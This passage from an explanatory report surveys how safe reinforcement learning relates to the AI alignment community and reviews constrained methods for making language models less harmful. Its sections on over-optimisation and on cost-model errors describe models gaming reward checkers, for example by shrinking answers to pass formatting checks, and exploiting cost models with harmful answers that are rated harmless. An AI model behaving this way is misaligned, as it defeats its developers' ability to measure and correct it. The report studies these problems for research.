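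This is good evidence that safe RL is a large part of peer-reviewed research on making AI safe, but weak evidence of contact between the communities, because the clusters group words rather than people. Two papers about the safe control of agents will share a cluster even if their authors have never heard of each other. The search also favored safe RL, since it matched any paper with "safe" and "reinforcement learning" in its title. It left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the result as a snapshot.

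### Maps that leave it out

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) faced the boundary problem again when they compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with the 383 papers they had collected earlier and added 1,397 more, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers.

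Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of organisations includes Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the Safe Robotics Lab, a Princeton group whose work is close to safe RL. It omits Peking University, where Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium. They also excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids. That rule is reasonable for a comparison with ethics, but it removes a kind of paper that safe RL researchers often write. The call for papers for the *2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023* (2023) invited work on aerospace, power systems and robotics.

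Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, came closest to using citations. They searched a map kept by their employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which groups research papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. They looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. A cluster qualified if at least half of its papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their keywords. This gave 42 clusters, which they narrowed to 13 by reading titles and then to eight by reading abstracts. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers in total.

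"Safe exploration" was one of the keywords, but none of the 13 clusters is about safe RL. All three robustness clusters contain work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Safe RL papers may have been scattered through larger clusters on RL or control, where they made up less than 5% of the papers. Toner and Acharya mention the same possibility for reward learning papers that use deep RL. If so, safe RL researchers in 2022 exchanged citations mostly with other RL researchers and control engineers. But the search could also have missed a safe RL cluster, because it used no other safe RL phrase, not even "safe reinforcement learning".

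More recent maps rely on categories. In 2026 a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It labeled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety, with the share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. The largest was interpretability, with 657 papers, and none was safe RL. The AI safety class was for work on frontier systems and misalignment, and the alternatives included a class for reliability and one for general capabilities. A paper on training a simulated robot to respect a safety constraint would probably fall into one of those two.

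*The Guardrail*, a website that also uses a language model to sort new papers, has no main area for safe RL either. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has a category called "RL safety" in its section *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. The category's description there mentions reward learning, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) and specification gaming, but not constraints. A postdoc at CHAI drew up a taxonomy in the same year that does list safe RL, with constrained MDPs and safe exploration among its examples. The postdoc warned that the taxonomy probably favoured the areas they knew best.

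| Map | What it covers | Place of safe RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers | One of four clusters of terms |
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters of papers that cite each other | In none of the 13 shortlisted clusters |
| Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 AI safety papers | In none of the 17 subdomains |
| *The Guardrail* | New papers, updated daily | In none of the 10 main areas |
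| Arb Research | Technical AI safety in 2025 | 11 papers on "RL safety", described without constraints |
| The CHAI postdoc's taxonomy | 27 technical topics | One topic, "Safe reinforcement learning & control" |

A history of AI safety's research directions from 2005 to mid-2026 shows why even a carefully drawn boundary goes out of date. It covers 323 events, such as grants and the founding of organisations, and includes yearly counts of papers. Papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. RLHF began as a safety topic, but researchers stopped treating it as one once every company training language models used it. The directions in the history include interpretability, AI control and agent foundations, but not safe RL. Its event counts partly reflect how thoroughly its maker searched each period.

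The first of these maps and the conference categories are both weak evidence of whether researchers in the two fields know each other's work. On that map, safe RL is part of AI safety, so it makes little sense to ask how far the two overlap, while the conference categories suggest that they hardly overlap.

### Co-authors and citations

Co-authorship is a more direct sign of contact. Social science PhD students at Columbia studied it in *What holds AI safety together* (2026). They hand-picked 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, starting with landmark papers and checking their choices against experts' reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

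In their network, a line joins any two people who wrote a paper together. For a paper with n authors, each line has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

A paper with two authors gives them a line of weight 1, while a paper with 17 authors gives each pair a line of weight 0.25. This keeps papers with many authors from dominating the graph.

Over 95% of authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had several affiliations across the papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter of authors by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published more papers than any other institutions but collaborated less widely than the leading universities.

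People who commented on the study thought 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS alone, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowships could also make universities look more central than they are, if fellows list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. The students agreed they should repeat the analysis with a larger, less selective list of papers.

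The students found that AI safety researchers form a connected community, but did not look at safe RL. Their method could be used to measure how many authors the two communities share if someone also built a list of safe RL papers and counted the people who appear on both lists. The result would still depend on the lists. If 50 people appeared on both a safe RL list of 500 authors and an AI safety list of 2,000, the overlap would be 10% of the safe RL community and 2.5% of the AI safety community.

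The students also considered studying citations but decided against it. Much of the field's work appears as forum posts and preprints, and they found no convincing way to weight citations by age. A citation may also express either approval or criticism, whereas co-authors have clearly worked together.

Some papers cite work from the other community. For example, alignment researchers Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues cite safe RL in their work on side effects. A few hand-picked examples cannot show how common this is, or whether safe RL researchers cite alignment work as often.

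None of these studies does a proper test, which would count citations in both directions and compare them with what chance would produce. For example, if safe RL made up 2% of machine learning papers but received 6% of the machine learning citations in alignment papers, alignment researchers would be citing it three times as often as expected.

### Workshops

The two communities have met most often at workshops attached to larger conferences. One of the earliest was "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness and Assurance", held at ICLR in 2019. Its organisers included Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who led the work on relative reachability. Its title includes both specification, which mainly concerns alignment researchers, and robustness, which mainly concerns safe RL researchers.

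An AI safety workshop also began in 2019 at IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, and a separate safe RL workshop followed there in 2022. The two merged in 2023. According to *AI Safety - Safe RL Joint Workshop* (2023), both organising committees thought a joint programme would be more compelling. But they kept their own members, deadlines and reviewing, and shared only the schedule and other common arrangements.

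The merged proceedings, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023), have 14 editors, four of whom came from the safe RL committee. The other ten include Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and engineers from Lockheed Martin and the software company ANSYS. One of the five sessions was devoted to safe RL, and another had RL in its title alongside robustness and adversarial attacks.

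Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for two groups that share a venue but run parallel sessions and talk past each other. They warn that each group may then reinvent the other's ideas without citing them. They devised the term for AI safety and AI ethics, but it largely fits the 2023 workshop, where a safe RL researcher could submit a paper, have it reviewed and present it without dealing with the other committee. The participants did attend the same event, however, and nobody recorded what they said to each other between sessions.

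The merger did not last in that form. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten organisers, and none of the four safe RL organisers is among them. The organisers wrote that they had added a particular focus on RL that year, but none of the eight accepted papers has RL in its title. Some contact continued among the reviewers, who included Javier García of the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, first author of the standard 2015 survey of safe RL.

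AAAI, another general AI conference, had a safety workshop with several of the same organisers. The workshop's 2023 programme, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp (*SafeAI@AAAI 2023*, 2023), includes a paper on learning rewards from several teachers by Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, and three co-authors. These workshops brought alignment researchers together with engineers who certify cars and aircraft, so they connected AI safety with traditional safety engineering at least as much as with safe RL.

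The two communities mixed more thoroughly at the 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts. The programme of the *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW)* (2024) lists a single committee of seven people. Three of them, Cameron Allen, Micah Carroll and Davis Foote, worked at CHAI, and CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning Safety Workshop (RLSW) @ RLC 2024* (2024) credits them with a significant part in organising the workshop. A fourth member, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, had worked with Turner on attainable utility preservation.

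The organisers announced a workshop on safe RL systems "aligned with human values", and the 17 accepted papers cover both safe RL and alignment. At least six titles concern constraints or safe learning. In one talk, Toshinori Kitamura presented a new Lagrangian-type algorithm for CMDPs, with a proof that it converges to an optimal policy. Later the same morning, Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington spoke about adapting RLHF to people with different preferences. In another paper, Carroll, Russell and others at Berkeley asked what alignment should mean when an AI system can influence what people want.

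More recently, general conferences have added alignment to their main programmes. AAAI created a special track for it, with its own volume of proceedings, the *AAAI-25 Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025), and repeated the track in 2026. This gives AI safety researchers a peer-reviewed venue, though the field still has no conference of its own. The Reinforcement Learning Conference has made a similar change. *Call for Papers* (Saha, 2025) lists "AI-Alignment" and RLHF alongside imitation learning and other standard RL topics for the 2026 conference.

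Workshops have continued, although few focus on RL. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, reported on a 2025 AAAI workshop about data and tests for AI safety. The second Safe AI workshop, scheduled for August 2026 at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, had a clearer link to safe RL. Du (2026), in *[CFP] 2nd Safe AI workshop @ UAI 2026 Amsterdam* advertised it on an RL mailing list and named Tom Everitt, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, as a speaker. Yali Du also co-wrote the review of safe RL by Gu and colleagues.

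The AI safety community also runs its own meetings. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), held in March, followed earlier ones in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego. Its stated purpose was to understand and reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level or better abilities. Krakovna was on the programme committee.

### People and groups in both communities

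Some of the people who developed the best-known safe RL methods also work on alignment. Scott Niekum co-wrote the 2017 paper on shielding with five others and now runs the SCALAR lab (Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At the 2024 workshop, Niekum spoke on the panel and had two co-authored papers, including one with the alignment researcher David Krueger on predicting what an RL agent will do next.

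Two more of the shielding authors appeared at shared venues. Bettina Könighofer helped organise the safe RL half of the 2023 joint workshop, and Ufuk Topcu co-authored a paper at the 2024 workshop. Half of the people who developed shielding therefore took part in workshops that alignment researchers also attended.

Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley has links to both communities that go back further. Abbeel co-wrote both Constrained Policy Optimization and the 2012 paper on safe exploration, and was one of CHAI's original principal investigators. A 2004 paper by Abbeel and Andrew Ng, on learning a task by inferring a demonstrator's reward, is among the three most cited works in Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters, as is a paper by Ng and Russell. RL and robotics researchers were among those studying how machines can learn what people want well before alignment became a field.

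Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, went on to work on AI safety at AI companies. Achiam later headed OpenAI's mission alignment team, and Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Their careers suggest that for some researchers, constrained RL was an early form of alignment research.

PKU-Alignment at Peking University is the clearest example of a whole group working in both communities. One member, Jiaming Ji, is the first author of Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, both standard safe RL tools, and of a long 2023 survey of AI alignment. The group has also used constrained RL to train language models. Its work makes it hard to assign every researcher to a single community.

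These examples show that several people who were central to safe RL have also worked on alignment. Shielding, Constrained Policy Optimization and the two main benchmarks each have at least one such author. But the examples came from looking for people who had worked in both fields, and a search of any two large fields will find some. Most safe RL researchers may have no connection to alignment.

### Funding

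Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Among the AI safety papers at the three machine learning conferences, 120 acknowledge its support. Ten acknowledge the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund.

Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the early work on alignment, has also supported safe RL researchers. Felix Berkenkamp, one of the main developers of safe-region methods, held an Open Philanthropy AI fellowship while working on a doctorate at ETH Zurich and later led RL research at the Bosch Center for AI.

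Government programmes now also link the two communities. The US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed about $74 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to find mathematical guarantees about advanced AI systems. Both programmes have aims close to the traditional interests of safe RL, but the totals do not show how much went to RL researchers.

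The history of research directions counts about $764 million in individual AI safety grants and programmes up to mid-2026. This total combines money that funders have paid out with budgets they have only announced, and some of the grants are for training and other general support for the field. The history does not list safe RL funding separately, and nobody has compiled a similar account for safe RL, so it is impossible to say what fraction of its funding comes from people worried about advanced AI.

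The dedicated funders are also becoming less important to AI safety itself. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a connection to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did, or about 16%. The list of organisations was incomplete, so the true share is somewhat higher, but most of the recent growth comes from researchers outside the original community. Some of them may have a background in safe RL, though the data do not show how many.

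### What keeps the communities apart

One obstacle is that AI safety researchers often put new ideas on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which academic databases do not index. A safe RL researcher who follows only journals and conferences will miss them. An example is AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its developers. The language model that sorted the conference papers found only nine on control in eight years, while Arb Research lists 22 for its 2025 review alone. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that conference proceedings miss much of the subject.

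This obstacle mainly affects safe RL researchers. Alignment researchers can easily find safe RL papers because most appear in ordinary academic venues, and the citations by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues suggest that some do. It is harder for a control engineer to discover that a forum post from several years ago is relevant to their problem.

The two communities differ more in the systems they study. The 2023 safe RL workshop focused on machines in the physical world, where, as its organisers put it, "one cannot run the experiment again if a catastrophe occurs". Most AI safety researchers now work on language models, and a proof that a pendulum will stay upright is of little immediate use for studying why a chatbot deceives its users.

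Differences in skills also separate the two communities. One AI safety researcher shared a list of safety papers from the main machine learning conferences but deliberately left out RL. The researcher's reasons included that RL research is hard to do well outside a larger RL group and that RL was a fairly small part of machine learning. People who entered AI safety through language models may therefore never have learned the mathematics of CMDPs.

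Safe RL is also divided internally. Nils Jansen, who works on shielding and related methods, told the 2022 safe RL workshop that machine learning, formal verification and control theory all contribute to the subject, but that these communities are often disconnected and "may not even be aware of each other's results". If specialists in shields and specialists in constrained RL overlook each other, their limited contact with alignment researchers is less surprising and need not reflect any disagreement about existential risk.

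The difference in systems is probably the most important of these obstacles. Funders in one community have already paid for work in the other, and researchers can read forum posts for free, but a method designed for a robot with a few sensors may need years of work before it is useful for a language model. This obstacle has also changed the most, because companies now use RL to train language models and the agents they build from them. An RL researcher can now work on alignment without leaving RL, which may be why the organisers of an RL conference now ask for papers on it.

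## Have safe reinforcement learning methods helped to align language models?

Safe RL methods have made small language models less harmful in experiments, often with little or no loss of helpfulness. The best-known example is Safe RLHF (2023), which treats harm as a cost and limits it with a Lagrangian method. Later methods offer stronger guarantees, but they all measure harm with a learned model that can be wrong.

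### How ordinary RLHF works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from this fine-tuned model:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people say which of two answers they prefer.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
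3. An RL algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

In RL terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole answer can count as a single action. Developers usually assume that the probability of people preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

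If one answer scores 2 points more than another, for example, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The RL step then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and π_ref is the fine-tuned model from which training started. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from that starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that maximising the learned reward directly makes answers worse.

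A single score causes trouble when a user asks for something harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is less harmful because it refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more helpful because it is complete and well organised. Anyone who has to choose the better answer must decide how much each quality matters.

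### Safe RLHF separates help from harm

Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the judgements made the labels somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

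The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero, so that a positive cost means a harmful answer and a negative cost means a harmless one. The language model then has to solve a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

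Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues solve this problem with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts λ, the weight on harm, during training.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters. They ran it for three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers, and added these to the training data. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Elo ratings are based on pairwise contests, and on the usual scale these gaps mean that the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness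 and 80% for harmlessness.

This is an early result from a weak model that had little prior safety training. Dai and colleagues wrote or selected the test prompts themselves, and each conversation had only one turn. The drop from 53% to 2% also includes the effect of three rounds of new data, so it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

To test whether Safe RLHF benefits from adjusting its penalty during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models to maximise the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. They tried seven multiples, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. Adjusting the penalty therefore seems to help, though the evidence comes from one small model.

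Other researchers soon extended the method to models that take images as well as text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reported that this version balanced helpfulness and safety better than the methods it was compared with.

### An average can hide harmful answers

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because RL methods cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

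Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a limit on a model's average cost can permit harmful answers. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is harmful. They call this "safety compensation". A chatbot could give dangerous answers to some users and still meet the limit by being extremely cautious with others. In one of their experiments, a model started with an average cost below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer.

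Their method, RePO, counts only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0). The two answers above then have costs of 0 and 5, so the cautious one can no longer compensate for the harmful one. The penalty weight never falls during training. Peng and colleagues prove that the resulting optimization problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but their algorithm only approximates the solution. After they trained Alpaca-7B with RePO, 96.08% of its answers met the requirement, compared with 90.58% after Safe RLHF. RePO raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01 points, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. Removing the compensation effect made the model safer without making it less helpful, at least according to the learned scores.

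### High confidence in the average

Developers can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of prompts, and an unsafe model may pass by luck. The 2025 paper by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference, deals with this problem. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then tests it on prompts kept out of training. The test computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

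$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here C̄ is the average cost over m test prompts, s is the standard deviation of those costs, and t is a number from statistical tables that grows with the confidence the developer requires. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 1,000 test prompts and a confidence level of 90%, U is about 0.003, so the model fails. With 4,000 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, U is about −0.1, so the model passes.

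With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm will not return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. Because this guarantee concerns the average, it allows safety compensation. It also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

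With δ set to 0.1, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the theory. In a separate test with five limits and one trial each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

HC-RLHF was also more helpful. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. A stricter limit cannot by itself raise the best score training can reach, so the gain in helpfulness probably came from other differences in training.

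### Limits on the worst answers

Another response is to control the most harmful answers, which form the tail of the cost distribution. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For example, a developer might limit the average cost of the worst 5% of answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for rewards, which trains the model to maximise the average reward of its worst answers.

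Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{ref}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of answers stay at or below, so only the worst 5% of answers exceed Q(0.95). The weight w determines how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights count every answer equally, and weights on the highest costs alone give CVaR.

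RAD guarantees that the weighted risk is at least κ lower than the reference model's, but only if the new model is no worse than the reference at every point where w is above zero. The constraint alone does not ensure this. Suppose all of the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, while half of the new model's have a cost of −20 and half have a cost of 5. With equal weights, the constraint's left-hand side is 0.5 × 20 = 10. This meets the limit of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although half the answers have become harmful. They report that the amount by which the new model is worse than the reference typically approaches zero by the end of training. Putting weight only on the worst answers would also rule out this example.

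The choice of reference model matters too. The experiments used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, and the cost model classified only 55% of its answers as safe, so it was not hard to be safer than the reference.

The CVaR version produced 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but on helpfulness it lost to Safe RLHF more often than it won. Three other weightings reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. Two versions were less safe than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, an independent GPT-4o-mini judge rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

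### Safety without retraining

Retraining a language model is expensive, and developers may have to repeat it whenever safety requirements change. Some methods instead leave the model unchanged and control which of its possible answers users see.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a safety budget. Its method, InferenceGuard, scores how unsafe each new piece of text is and subtracts that score from the budget. If the budget is 10 and the first sentence scores 6, a second sentence scoring 5 would exceed the budget, so the method searches for a different continuation. Like a shield, InferenceGuard restricts individual actions instead of an average.

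Ji and colleagues prove that the best policy for this problem keeps the total cost within the budget with probability 1. The theorem assumes that some policy can finish its answers within the budget, that costs are never negative, and that the search finds the best policy. The working system relaxes the last assumption by sampling several continuations at a time and using a small neural network to predict which will stay within budget.

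With InferenceGuard and a budget of 10, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within the budget, as did 100% of answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF. InferenceGuard also had the highest helpfulness scores of the methods compared on Beaver. The Alpaca result shows that the working system can fall well short of the "almost sure" safety in the theorem. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to future work.

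Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a simpler approach called LARA. It scores each candidate answer as

$$r_{\lambda}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

and in its simplest use the system samples several complete answers and shows the user the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates are:

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
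|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but dangerous answer | 5 | 6 | **5** | 1.4 | −7 |
| Careful answer | 4 | 1 | 4 | **3.4** | 2 |
| Refusal | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3.2 | **6** |

A higher λ makes the chosen answers safer on average and usually less helpful. LARA tests values of λ on a small set of prompts and selects the lowest one that meets the cost limit. In the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, this value was 0.6.

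The guarantee covers only the average cost, and only when the system chooses between complete answers. It also depends on the test prompts resembling those of real users. Chittepu and colleagues call their method a heuristic when it is used in the many systems that steer the model one word or word fragment at a time. LARA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that avoid retraining, but Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

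### Constraints against over-optimising the reward

The same mathematics can also address over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. This can happen because a reward model only approximates what people want. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how Leo Gao and colleagues studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and checked whether raising the smaller models' scores also raised the gold model's score. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

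Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a constrained version of RLHF in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains the method and uses it as a baseline. The developer first finds the "proxy point", the learned score beyond which true quality starts to fall. Training then aims for that score instead of the highest possible one:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]=r^{*}$$

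Here r* is the proxy point. For example, if the quality of a model's summaries peaks at a learned score of 4, training should bring the score to 4 and keep it there. This version constrains the reward itself, whereas Safe RLHF maximizes the reward and constrains harm.

The proxy point is hard to find. The 2025 paper compared the learned scores of models trained without any penalty for drift with a gold model's scores. A developer working with real users has no gold model and would need many fresh human judgements instead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that true quality may start to fall while the learned score is still rising, so developers cannot find the point by watching the learned score alone.

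*LIFT* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward that checked only whether responses followed formatting rules, not whether they answered the question. Over 390 training steps, the median response shrank from 114 words to 18. By then, 38% of responses were under 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A limit based on the same checker would not have caught these short responses.

Later researchers have constrained other quantities:

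- *IR³* (2026) separates the learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects reward hacking. One of its four remedies sets a hard limit on the second part and adjusts the penalty as a Lagrangian method does.
- Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit how training can change the model's parameters, allowing only directions taken from a run without reward hacking. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the point at which the model began to exploit shortcuts.

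These methods need a trustworthy example of good behaviour or a way to recognise hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that if developers know exactly what the exploit is, a hard constraint can sometimes remove it more directly than a penalty.

### When the cost model is wrong

Every safety guarantee above concerns the output of a cost model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy can exploit regions where a reward model is confident but wrong. A cost model learns harm from human judgements just as a reward model learns helpfulness, so it has the same weakness. A policy could exploit it by giving harmful answers that the cost model rates as harmless.

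In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, when the data included prompts from deliberate attacks. When comparing two answers, the models correctly identified the more harmful one about three times in four.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, half of them harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14% of each half. It then classifies 430 harmless answers and 70 harmful ones as safe. A system that shows users only these 500 answers appears perfectly safe according to the cost model, but 14% of the answers are harmful. RL could raise this share, because a complete answer to a dangerous request may earn a high reward for helpfulness.

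The human evaluation of Safe RLHF is the best evidence that this need not happen. Crowdworkers, rather than the cost model, judged the final answers and found only 2.45% of them harmful. The repeated rounds of training probably helped, since researchers looked for failures and collected new labels between rounds.

Other comparisons are less reassuring. Peng and colleagues evaluated their models both with a cost model, which had also guided RePO's training, and with GPT-4:

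| Model based on Alpaca-7B | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO, which learns from preferences without RL | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |

Both judges found large improvements, so the methods did more than exploit the cost model. But the gap between the judges grew from 20 percentage points for the original model to 39 for Safe RLHF, and they ranked the safety of Safe RLHF and SACPO differently. These results are consistent with over-optimising a cost model but don't prove it, because GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts.

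The LARA experiments raise a similar doubt. According to a separate cost model, raising λ from zero made the answers much less harmful. But when the system chose between complete answers, GPT-4o-mini rated them almost equally harmless at every λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the GPT judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. They therefore recommend the learned models for this kind of test.

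This explanation is plausible, but the recommended models are not fully independent of LARA's reward and cost models. The recommended models come from PKU-Alignment, the group behind Safe RLHF, and LARA's models were trained on the same group's *BeaverTails* (2023) data. If the group's labels contain a consistent error, both sets of models may repeat it. Human ratings of the same answers would help to test the explanation.

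Even a cost model that matched its labels perfectly could miss some harmful answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A labeller might not notice, for example, that a confident medical answer recommends a dangerous dose.

In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) tried learning the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour instead. They tested this in a text-based navigation game, where the learned constraints led to fewer violations after the danger zones moved. A small game cannot show whether the method would work for the harms people care about in a chatbot.

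### Use by leading laboratories

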